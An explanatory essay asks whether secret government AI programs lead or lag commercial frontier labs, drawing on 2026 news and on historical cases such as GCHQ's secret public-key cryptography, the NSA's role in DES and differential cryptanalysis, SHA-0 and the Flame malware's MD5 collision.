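# Whether secret state AI programs lead or lag commercial frontier labs

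## What it means for a secret program to lead or lag

Intelligence agencies have long worked with artificial intelligence in secret. A secret state AI program is work by or for a government to build or adapt AI systems whose existence, methods or abilities are classified. The most capable AI models known to the public come from a few companies called frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders have to use indirect evidence to judge whether secret programs are ahead of these labs or behind them, because governments do not describe their classified systems and the labs keep some of their best models in-house.

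In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that this "spooked" the agency and that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause the work. The agency's alarm is hard to interpret, because it would dislike seeing companies reach these results whether it had found them years ago or had never seen them before.

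### The two common answers

Some people assume, based on precedent, that agencies hold better AI than the public knows about. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which underlies secure web connections, years before academics did and kept it secret for more than two decades. According to VandeHei, some of the best tools at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, have long been highly classified. They reason that if an agency could once be years ahead in a branch of mathematics without anyone outside noticing, the absence of a visible state model does little to prove that agencies lack one.

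Others reply that no government could hide a frontier model, because the chips, staff and money would leave traces. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) denied that the public sector could "create its own shadow version of what the AI industry has collectively done". He was writing about publicly funded AI rather than secret programs, and he argued partly that industry, government and universities had built the common foundation together. A secret program would need the same foundation but could consult fewer of the people who built it.

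Officials with access to classified information have mostly spoken as if the companies were ahead. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that private companies were leading the development of AI. He contrasted this with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where the government took an early and critical role. A year earlier, Gilbert Herrera, who ran the NSA's research directorate, went further. His job included preventing technological surprise, yet he told The Record in *The NSA's research chief on emerging tech* (2023) that AI was developing "much faster than I ever expected". Officials guarding a secret program might well talk like this, but Herrera could have protected one by saying less. His surprise is modest evidence against the idea that the NSA had better language models in 2023.

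The two camps are partly talking about different things. GCHQ's discovery was an idea that a few mathematicians could work out on paper, whereas a frontier model is closer to an industrial product.

### How developers make a frontier model

A general-purpose AI model is a very large network of numbers, called weights, that developers adjust by training. In pretraining, they feed the network enormous quantities of text, images and other data so that it picks up general patterns. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model for particular uses by showing it good examples, or by rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones. This further training takes less computing power but a great deal of labour. Running the finished model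 also requires chips, and recent models need more of them because they generate long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Bengio and colleagues estimated that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A state would find some of these stages much easier to hide than others. Frontier pretraining requires large buildings full of chips and the electricity to run them. An agency could further train somebody else's model on secret data with far less hardware. The finished weights are a file that a person can copy, but the file is of little use without the machines to run it. In 2026, for example, a shortage of advanced chips on classified networks kept the CIA and the NSA from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Philadelphia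 Inquirer.

### Classification and clearance

Governments keep such work secret by classifying it, which makes it an offence or a breach of duty to share it with people who lack permission to see it. In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels, confidential, secret and top secret, based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure, from "damage" to national security up to "exceptionally grave damage". Officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, including cryptology and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure.

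Under the order, officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, which leaves much of machine learning outside the classification system unless the work has a military or intelligence purpose. No information may stay classified indefinitely. The limit is usually ten years, or up to 25 if the subject is sensitive enough, with longer exceptions for such things as the identities of human sources. A secret AI method from 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, could therefore lawfully stay hidden into the 2040s. A lab that trains a model with its own money on its own chips has trade secrets rather than classified information, and it can decide what to publish unless the government acquires some control over the information.

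A security clearance is a government's decision, usually after a background investigation, that a person may see secrets up to a given level. To see a particular piece of information, a cleared person must also need it for their work. Agencies enforce this through compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets among small groups and telling each group only what its task requires. An official with a top secret clearance can therefore sincerely deny knowing of a program in the same building.

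### Measuring a lead

The lead time of a secret discovery or capability is the interval before the same thing appears independently in public:

lead time = public date − secret date

In 1973, Clifford Cocks at GCHQ devised essentially the same encryption scheme that three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1977, so GCHQ had a lead of about four years. GCHQ did not acknowledge his work until 1997, but that does not lengthen the lead, which ended with the 1977 publication.

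A negative result means the secret program lags. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. Microsoft announced on May 7, 2024 that it was offering the model for top-secret networks (Bajak, 2024, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*), but the product still needed accreditation before anyone could use it for classified work. Classified networks were therefore at least fourteen months behind ordinary subscribers in access to GPT-4.

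Outsiders can measure how far a secret program led or lagged only after it is disclosed, which biases the record in two directions. An ongoing lead has no public date, so the longest leads may be missing. Agencies also have more reason to publicize a success than a secret project that fell behind the universities, so failures may be missing too.

The date chosen for the commercial model matters even more. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release, so the top-secret networks were about 21 months behind OpenAI itself, rather than the fourteen counted from release. In general, a state's gap with a lab differs from its gap with the public by however long the lab holds the model back. In 2025, for example, OpenAI reached a gold-medal score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems with an unreleased experimental model. Bengio and colleagues note how little outsiders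 know about systems that companies use only internally.

An agency can be ahead of the public and behind a lab at the same time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small number of government agencies, banks and other firms access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but withheld it from general release. The NSA was using it by May. The agency then had a lead over anything the public could buy, but not over Anthropic, which had trained the model. A White House order of June 2026 set up a voluntary version of this arrangement, under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). This can put an agency a month ahead of those partners, but not ahead of the developer.

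A third way to judge a secret program is to compare it with published research, which can show that an apparent lead isn't one. In 2019 the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images, to write evidence summaries for US agencies during an operation against Chinese fentanyl traffickers. Bajak stressed that this was three years before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was a consumer product based on older research. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design used in most language models, in 2017, and OpenAI had described its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019. Rhombus was a private firm working on unclassified data, and nothing in the account suggests that it knew a method missing from the published literature. The agencies had adopted a known technology early, which is useful to them but is little evidence of how advanced secret research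 was.

### Knowledge, tools and general models

The kind of lead a state has matters as much as how it is measured. A state can lead in knowledge by having a theorem or method that others lack, as GCHQ did with public-key cryptography. Such knowledge is easy to store and few people need to know it, but an outsider who has the same idea can end the lead in a day.

Tools are working exploits, pieces of code that use a software flaw to break into a system, together with the infrastructure that delivers and controls them. In 2008, a highly advanced hacking group widely linked to the NSA, which the security firm Kaspersky named the Equation Group, wrote a worm that spread through a Windows flaw not publicly known until 2010. The group's advantage came from finding the flaw and building a reliable tool to use it, which required no deeper theory of computing than the public had. Because the software's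 maker can repair the flaw, an agency that wants a lasting lead has to keep developing new tools.

For general-purpose models, the evidence so far points to a lag. In addition to the case of GPT-4, there is an order from the White House. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defence and intelligence agencies to change their procurement to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff, which suggests that those staff were behind. However, the order concerns the workforce at large and does not rule out a better model inside a small compartment. The lag can also be short. In August 2026, a Pentagon official told reporters that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

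The same agency can lead in one area and lag in another. The NSA had classified code-breaking tools and decades of expertise in attacking networks, but by August 2026 it was experimenting with Mythos, a company's model, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

A lead in knowledge could in principle become a lead in general models. If an agency had discovered a training method that needed, say, a hundredth of the usual computing power, the objection about visible data centers would be much weaker. This is probably the best argument that believers in secret state AI can make. But it requires the agency to have made a major discovery in a field where the labs employ many people to look for exactly that. And unlike cryptography in the 1970s, AI research has not been largely confined to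 the agencies.

### Build, buy, compel, steal

A state can build an AI model, buy one, take one by legal force or steal one. It must build its own to get a general model that is better than every lab's. A model it gets any other way starts out no better than the original, although the state may then improve it for a narrow purpose with data or tools that the lab does not have.

Under the June 2026 memorandum, US agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source AI, but may develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. Some government projects to build AI are narrow. In December 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and other imagery, asked for proposals for a new type of generative model based on its imagery, because existing models "don't understand the basics of geography", its director of innovation said. The Washington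 Times (2025) reported that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a far larger project, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The commissioners evidently did not think the country already had such a program, though they might not have been told about one.

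Intelligence agencies usually buy AI capability. By 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a system the CIA built on several companies' commercial models. An agency can use a model through the company's own service, run a copy inside a government facility, or get access only for security tests. These arrangements give it very different degrees of control. Agencies can also lose access to models they buy, as parts of the NSA temporarily did with Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls.

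A state may turn to compulsion when a company refuses to sell on its terms. The newsletter ExoBrain reported that in February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military use of Anthropic's Claude models and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Pentagon also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, and later did so. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. A legal order can secure a model or a service, but it is a poor way to get researchers to work willingly on the next one.

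Theft can mean copying a model's weights or distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have accused AI companies based in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation spreads capability cheaply, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to imitate. US intelligence officials fear, according to VandeHei, that China could steal the labs' unpublished work on encryption. Unlike distillation, that theft would immediately put the thief ahead of public science.

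## GCHQ's secret invention of public-key cryptography

GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography began with a logistics problem. In conventional encryption, the sender scrambles a message with a key, which is a secret number or setting, and the recipient needs the same key to unscramble it. Someone therefore has to deliver the key before the two can communicate securely. Giving every pair among 1,000 radio stations its own key requires 499,500 keys, which must be replaced each time they expire.

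James Ellis worked at CESG, the part of GCHQ that protected the government's own communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalled that by the 1960s managing cryptographic keys was "a headache for the armed forces". Like everyone else, he assumed that two people could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret, because an interceptor who knew everything the recipient knew could read whatever the recipient read.

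### Ellis's proof

Ellis changed his mind after finding a Bell Telephone report from 1944. Its unnamed author suggested that the person receiving a telephone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient had made it and could subtract it. The scheme was impractical, but it required no shared key because the recipient took part in the encryption. One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether ordinary ciphers could work this way, and he proved within a few minutes that they could. He circulated the proof inside CESG in January 1970 under the name "non-secret encryption".

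The proof treats encryption as looking things up in enormous tables. There are three, and the eavesdropper may have copies of them all.

1. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table to get x, and sends x to the sender.
2. The sender looks up x and the message together in the second table to get the ciphertext, and sends that back.
3. The recipient looks up the ciphertext and k together in the third table, which gives the message.

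The third table can be filled in so that the last step always works. If the tables are large and random enough, the eavesdropper cannot work backwards from x to k, and without k he cannot use the third table. In modern terms, x is the public key and k is the private key. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares the idea to a man who leaves open padlocks at every post office. Anyone can snap one shut on a box, but only he can open it.

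No one could build large enough tables, so Ellis needed arithmetic that would do the same job. His number theory was weak, and he left the search to others. Nobody at GCHQ succeeded for more than three years, and some of those who tried thought the idea "crazy", according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*.

### Cocks's method

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after giving up a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. Within six weeks, his mentor described the problem to him, and he worked out the basis of a solution at home overnight. He thought it helped that he hadn't realised how many people had already failed to solve it.

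Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, needed little more than a page. His method depends on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from their product is hard. The recipient chooses primes p and q, keeps them secret and announces the product n. The sender writes the message as a number m smaller than n and calculates

c = mⁿ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n.

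Suppose that p = 7 and q = 11, so n = 77, and that the message is 2. The sender calculates 2⁷⁷ mod 77, which is 18, and transmits 18. The recipient needs an exponent d that reverses the process, and finds it from

77 × d = 1 mod 30

where 30 is the smallest number that both p − 1 and q − 1 (here 6 and 10) divide exactly. The answer is d = 23, because 77 × 23 = 1,771, which is 59 × 30 + 1. Raising 2 to the power 30 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 7 and by 11, so the 59 thirties have no effect and only 2¹ remains. The recipient duly finds that 18²³ mod 77 = 2. Cocks used a shortcut with two smaller exponents, here 3 and 5, one for each prime, which gives the same result with less work.

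An eavesdropper knows 77 and 18. To find 23 she needs the 30, which requires knowing 7 and 11, the factors of 77. Anyone can factor 77, but Cocks estimated that the work of factoring n grows roughly with its fourth root, while the legitimate users' work grows only with a small power of the number of digits in n. For a 100-digit n, his formulas imply about 10²⁵ steps for the eavesdropper and perhaps ten million for the users.

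In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the scheme now called RSA. The recipient chooses an encryption exponent e, subject to some conditions, and announces it along with n. Cocks's scheme is the special case in which e = n. If n = 77, the recipient could instead choose e = 7, for which the decryption exponent d is 13. The message 2 then becomes 51, and 51¹³ mod 77 gives 2 again. A small e makes encryption much quicker, but Ellis was right to call the two algorithms variants of the same method.

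### Williamson's exchange

Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, described a different scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). It uses three transmissions. The sender scrambles the message with a secret exponent and sends it to the recipient, who scrambles it again with another secret exponent and returns it. The sender then removes the first layer and sends the message back, and the recipient removes the second.

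He later found a simpler way for two sides to create a shared key without already having a secret in common. Both know a base and a modulus, say 2 and 11. One side picks the secret number 3 and sends 2³ = 8. The other picks 4 and sends 2⁴ mod 11 = 5. The first raises 5 to the power 3, the second raises 8 to the power 4, and both get 4 (mod 11). An eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 5, but to get the key she apparently has to work out which exponent produced one of them, which is very hard when the numbers are large.

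Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published this exchange in November 1976. Williamson's *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, dated 10 August 1976, contains the earliest known written version of it. A New York Times report, reproduced in UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000), dated his discovery to 1974, but his memo of January 1974 contains only the scheme with three transmissions. Ellis recalled that Williamson thought of the simpler exchange much earlier than he wrote it up, so GCHQ's lead may be longer than the documents show.

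| Step | Secret document | Open publication | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or proposal that encryption can work without a shared key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

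Cocks's lead grows to four years and three months if it is measured to February 1978, when RSA appeared in a journal. On any count, GCHQ's lead was longest for the bare concept and much shorter for usable methods.

### The 1997 disclosure

GCHQ kept the work secret until 16 December 1997, when it put Ellis's history on the web. Ellis had written it in 1987 and died three weeks before its release. A GCHQ spokesman attributed the publication to a government-wide "drive for openness". Cocks gave Chalkdust a more practical reason. He was about to give a public talk on newer work, and GCHQ expected people to ask about his part in the early discoveries.

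Some historians were suspicious of GCHQ's release. Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers* (1999), reported that Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, found it "thoroughly unsatisfactory". GCHQ had published retyped versions of the papers and would not supply the originals, so nobody could check whether it had improved them. GCHQ answered part of this complaint in 2016, when its director, Hannigan, announced the release of facsimiles of two of Ellis's 1970 papers in a speech at MIT, *Front doors and strong locks*.

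Better evidence comes from American documents that their writers never expected the public to read. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* describes a memorandum of 15 October 1976 in which Andrew Arenth, who worked on communications security at the NSA, mentioned a top secret 1974 paper by Williamson. GCHQ did not make its claim until 1997, so it would have had no reason to invent a history for it in 1976.

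### Why so little came of it

GCHQ shared Cocks's method with its allies and seriously considered building it. Cocks told Chalkdust that the agency decided, correctly in his view, that the method was too expensive. It would have needed special-purpose hardware and still been very slow, and the aim had been to save money on distributing keys. Williamson was more hopeful. He guessed that a minicomputer would take five minutes to establish 1,600 bits of key, enough to encrypt about 200 characters, but that special hardware could easily reach the speed of a telegraph. He thought GCHQ could build such a system with 1976 technology. Cost was therefore a serious obstacle but probably not the only one.

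Williamson also wrote in the same memo that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption", because he could not prove that breaking his method required any minimum amount of work. He wanted help from someone who knew more number theory, and he regretted lacking the background to follow new research on the complexity of computation. Campbell argued that an academic in this position could have consulted the best people in the world, whereas Williamson could not. This seems right, though outside experts could not have given him a proof either. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had no proof for their own scheme, but by publishing it they invited other mathematicians to attack it, and each failed attack gave engineers more reason to trust it.

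According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), the British also seem to have missed digital signatures, which are numbers that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. Cocks's scheme could already make them. With n = 77, the holder of the secret exponent 23 can sign the message 2 by calculating 2²³ mod 77 = 74. Anyone can then raise 74 to the public power 77, modulo 77, get 2 back, and conclude that the signer knew the secret. In the opening lines of their paper, reprinted in Living Internet's *Public Key Cryptography (PKC) History*, Diffie and Hellman asked for an equivalent of a written signature as well as an easier way to distribute keys. Ellis noted in 1987 that RSA works symmetrically, but the only benefit he mentioned was simpler equipment. He had promised to leave out specific applications, so his silence on signatures doesn't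 settle whether GCHQ had thought of them.

### What the NSA did with it

The NSA studied the British idea for years without adopting it. By Bomgardner's account, Ellis read Diffie and Hellman's conference paper in July 1976 and judged that they had little idea how to make their concept work. Diffie and Hellman found a method the next month. Arenth concluded that non-secret encryption was no longer a secret. In 1979, the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler worried that outsiders would erode the agency's technical advantage by discovering and spreading such ideas.

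In July 1981 an internal NSA lecturer explained why the agency had not rushed to adopt public-key cryptography (PKC). The main reason was doubt about its security. Mathematicians had not found a fast way of factoring, but one might still exist, and few people had ever had much reason to look for it. The lecturer also complained that keys would need about 1,000 bits, that a single transmission error would ruin a whole message, and that an impostor could supply his own key and pretend to be anybody. The agency was "not yet prepared to accept PKC as a wave of the future". He did see a possible use for it in sending short messages to resupply conventional keys, which is close to how secure web connections use it now.

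NSA director Bobby Inman once claimed that the agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s, but Campbell found no evidence for this and suspected that Inman had received an incomplete briefing on the British work. The 1981 lecture supports Campbell, because the lecturer credited a British colleague before an audience with security clearances and mentioned no American inventor.

According to Schneier, the first military device to use public-key methods was the STU-III secure telephone. The NSA introduced it in 1986 or 1987, according to Crypto Museum's *STU-III*, about thirteen years after Cocks's memo and nine or ten after the open publication of RSA. Meanwhile, American weapons engineers had put RSA into sealed monitoring boxes around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan to help verify arms control treaties. One of the leading designers, a government engineer with an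 immediate use for the idea, told Campbell that he first heard of it from Scientific American, not from the allies' secret work.

### An idea and a capability

Secrecy may still have helped the agencies, since each year without good public encryption made it easier for them to read other countries' messages. But being first did little for GCHQ's own communications. Diffie said that within an hour of their meeting Ellis told him, "You did much more with this than we did."

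GCHQ's work shows that a few people with pencil and paper can get years ahead in secret, as believers in secret state AI argue. But hardly anyone outside government worked on cryptography at the time. Hellman's colleagues regarded the subject as "born classified", and he and Diffie each found the other to be the best-informed person he had met who was willing to talk. GCHQ's lead disappeared within a few years once a handful of academics took up the problem. An agency that made a secret discovery in AI would have many more rivals, and turning the discovery into a working model could be very expensive. An agency can benefit sooner from secret knowledge if it already has a use for it, as the NSA did with differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers.

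## The NSA's lead in cryptanalysis and how it shrank

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) was looking for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. It chose an IBM design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. While testing ciphers of this kind, IBM's designers learned of an attack that did not become public until 1990. The attack could help break other countries' ciphers and strengthen American ones, and the NSA wanted it kept secret.

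### How differential cryptanalysis works

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time under a 56-bit key, in 16 rounds. Each round combines half of the block with some key bits and passes it through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The result alters the other half of the block, and the halves then swap roles. Anyone who tries to trace a single message through the rounds soon loses track of it, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box.

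Differential cryptanalysis gets around the problem by using two messages and tracking only where they differ. DES mixes in the key with XOR (written ⊕), an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Because both messages meet the same key bits k, the key cancels out of the difference between them:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker chooses a fixed difference and gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that have it.
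2. From the published S-boxes, the attacker calculates how the difference is likely to spread from round to round, and finds the likeliest path.
3. When a pair seems to have followed that path, the attacker works backwards from its ciphertexts to the key bits that could have produced them.

The best path for DES repeats every two rounds. In one round, the two messages are identical in the half that enters the S-boxes, so no new difference can arise. In the next, the difference enters three S-boxes, and each must give the same output for both messages. The probabilities of this are 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, which multiply to about 1 in 234. It must happen six times in thirteen rounds, so a pair follows the whole path about once in 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, attempts.

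Lists in *Differential Cryptanalysis* (Biham, 2014) show how the third step works for a single S-box in the last round, where the ciphertext reveals the message bits going in. Suppose those bits are 100001 for one message and 101000 for the other, and the outputs should differ only in their last bit. Only two S-box inputs, 110011 and 111010, allow this. The key must have turned 100001 into one of them, so its six bits here are 010010 or 011011. A second pair has 001100 and 001101 going in and outputs that should differ in all four bits. This leaves four candidates, 010010, 010011, 100110 and 100111, of which only 010010 also fits the first pair.

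Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli academics, developed the attack openly from 1988. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* showed how to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. The real cipher has 16 rounds, and extending the attack in the same way to cover the last one made it slower than trying every key. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (1993) described a way to add the round without this slowdown. Messages were encrypted in batches of 8,192, arranged so that some pairs in each batch would cancel whatever difference the first round introduced. The attack needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, but could discard more than 99.9% of the ciphertexts immediately. Analysing the rest took as much work as 2³⁷ encryptions, compared with 2⁵⁵ for trying the keys.

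This was a major theoretical result but almost useless in practice. An attacker can try keys on any computer, but only a machine that holds the secret key can encrypt the chosen messages. That machine would have to encrypt the attacker's messages for about four and a half years at a million blocks a second.

### Sixteen years of silence

DES resisted the attack so well because its designers had prepared for it. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), who had been on the IBM design team, disclosed that the team knew the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". One of the team's rules was that no more than eight of the 32 input pairs with a given difference could produce the same output difference, so each S-box the difference entered would cut the attacker's chances to a quarter or less. Other rules made differences spread to new S-boxes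 in neighbouring rounds. The designers also knew that the most dangerous pattern, which Biham and Shamir later used, involved three S-boxes in every second round, and they arranged the S-boxes to make it as unlikely as they could.

IBM published the cipher but not these design rules. According to Coppersmith, the decision followed discussions with the NSA. Publishing the rules would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, reducing the American advantage over other countries. At an NBS workshop in September 1977, outside experts complained that they could not fully assess DES without the rules. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information and that the agency had asked IBM not to discuss it publicly. Many people concluded that DES contained a trapdoor.

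The lead was 16 years, measured from 1974 to the open publication of the method in 1990, or about 14 if measured to a 1988 attack on a Japanese cipher that used some of the same ideas. The NSA may have known the method before 1974, since Coppersmith dates only IBM's knowledge. The lead was much longer than GCHQ's in public-key cryptography, but the NSA shared it with IBM, a commercial company, and kept it partly by persuading IBM to say nothing.

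IBM's designers probably did not foresee linear cryptanalysis, which the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. It uses equations between message, ciphertext and key bits that hold slightly more or less often than they would by chance. Matsui's first attack on full DES also needed about 2⁴⁷ messages, but the attacker only had to know them, not choose them. Coppersmith identified a stronger design rule that would have given DES more protection, and as far as he could remember, the team had not used it. It is harder to say whether the NSA foresaw the attack, because an agency that wanted to read some DES traffic would have had a reason not to mention it.

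### The shortened key

The NSA's influence on the key length is much better documented than the alleged trapdoor. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise reduced the work of an exhaustive search by a factor of 256. A 48-bit key would have reduced it by a factor of 65,536.

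The NSA had been divided over whether to help with a public encryption standard. A good cipher might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, but the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting American government and defence industry telephone calls on a large scale. After deciding to help, it asked whether a standard could resist everything except a massive search of the keys, yet still be breakable by someone with very sophisticated and expensive equipment. It worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher's S-boxes and pressed for a shorter key.

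The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) cleared the agency of tampering. Its summary says that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and helped only indirectly with the S-boxes, and that IBM made all the decisions. The NSA's own account is less favorable to the agency, but in both accounts the NSA wanted a smaller key and did not sabotage the algorithm.

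Outsiders could estimate how secure DES's short key was without knowing any secret mathematics. At a workshop in 1976, NBS officials said that a search would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought someone could build a special machine for $10 million to $12 million that would finish in six months to ten years. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built one for less than $250,000, and it found a DES key in 56 hours. Any advantage the NSA used against DES came from its budget, and that advantage shrank as chips got cheaper.

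### Why outsiders caught up

According to the NSA's own history, the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". In 1977 an NSA employee, writing on his own initiative, warned an engineering society that papers at a coming conference might break arms export rules. The agency's lawyers then drafted a bill that would have let a new board restrict sensitive cryptographic work for up to five years, with prison for offenders. The bill never became law. Researchers could instead submit papers for review before publication under a voluntary arrangement, and the reviewers asked for very few changes.

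Meanwhile, another government agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), funded both Hellman's and Rivest's research and refused to give the NSA control over its grants. The NSA had seen Rivest's application, but the wording was so general that the agency missed its significance and returned it without comment.

Over the next two decades, cryptography became an ordinary academic subject with its own conferences, journals and careers. Researchers made their names by breaking one another's ciphers. NBS's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), eventually used this kind of public scrutiny to choose standards. In 1997 it invited anyone to propose a replacement for DES. Over the next three years, fifteen teams submitted designs and attacked one another's in public. NIST chose the cipher designed by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).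 It chose the hash function SHA-3 in the same way between 2007 and 2012.

In 2003 the NSA approved AES for protecting information up to top secret. It is unlikely to have done so if it knew of a practical attack that it thought a rival might also find. It might still have known of an attack that it believed only it could carry out, but relying on that belief would have been a large risk to its own government's secrets.

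### From SHA-0 to Flame

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, which a computer can sign in place of the message. Finding a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint, should be practically impossible. In 1993 NIST issued the NSA's Secure Hash Algorithm, now called SHA-0, which produces 160-bit fingerprints. An attacker trying messages at random should need about 2⁸⁰ attempts to find a collision. Two years later the government made one small change, adding a one-bit rotation to the step that expands the message, and cited a technical weakness that it did not describe.

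Within a few years, outsiders worked out why the NSA had added a rotation to SHA-0 without explanation. In 1998, Chabaud and Joux published *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, which described an attack that needed 2⁶¹ steps. They worked at the French military's electronics centre, so the open research that caught up with the NSA came partly from another state. Their method did no better than random search against SHA-1, the altered version, which is good evidence that the rotation fixed a real weakness. Joux produced an actual SHA-0 collision in 2004, using 80,000 hours of processor time.

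The NSA's lead over open research was therefore about three years. The episode suggests that the agency did not know of the attack in 1993, or it would presumably have fixed the function before releasing it. The repair lasted only until 2005, when the Chinese mathematician Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues showed how to find collisions in SHA-1 with less work than brute force requires.

The Skipjack cipher reflects better on the NSA. The agency designed it in secret for the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that would have let the government recover users' keys, and declassified it in 1998. Skipjack has an 80-bit key and 32 rounds. Within a day of its release, academics had an attack on a version with 16 rounds. Within months they had one on 31 rounds, using differences that can never occur instead of likely ones, but it was only slightly faster than trying every key and did not extend to the full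 cipher.

One round is a very thin margin. Perhaps the NSA had known the new technique for years and used only as many rounds as it needed, much as DES had just enough rounds to resist the first published differential attack, or perhaps it didn't know the technique and was lucky. A cautious designer who could foresee such an attack would normally leave a larger margin, so the result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks.

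The best evidence for later years comes from a real attack. In May 2012 investigators found Flame, an espionage program that had infected computers mainly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. The Washington Post reported, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had built it together. Flame spread by posing as a Windows update. Its makers had got Microsoft's licensing system to sign a harmless-looking certificate using MD5, an old hash function. They had also prepared a second certificate that could be used to sign software and had the same MD5 hash, so Microsoft's signature was valid for both.

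Only the second certificate was available to investigators. In *Counter-Cryptanalysis*, Stevens (2013) described how he reconstructed the colliding part of the missing one. He tried each of the few message differences known to be useful in such attacks and checked whether the two computations produced the same result. He had helped to invent the public version of the attack and expected to find his own method, but he found an unpublished variant. At the time his institute, CWI in Amsterdam, quoted him as saying that the design "required world-class cryptanalysis".

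Fillinger and Stevens studied Flame's attack more closely and were less impressed. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, they estimated that each collision took about 7 × 10¹⁴ evaluations of MD5's core function, some 27 times as many as the best public attack required. That is about 40,000 hours on one processor core, or three days on 560 cores, which a university group could manage. They found considerable expertise but "no indications at all of superior techniques". Flame's makers had also adapted the patterns of differences that Wang and her colleagues used to break MD5 in 2004, so in this case knowledge had passed from the open literature to a secret program.

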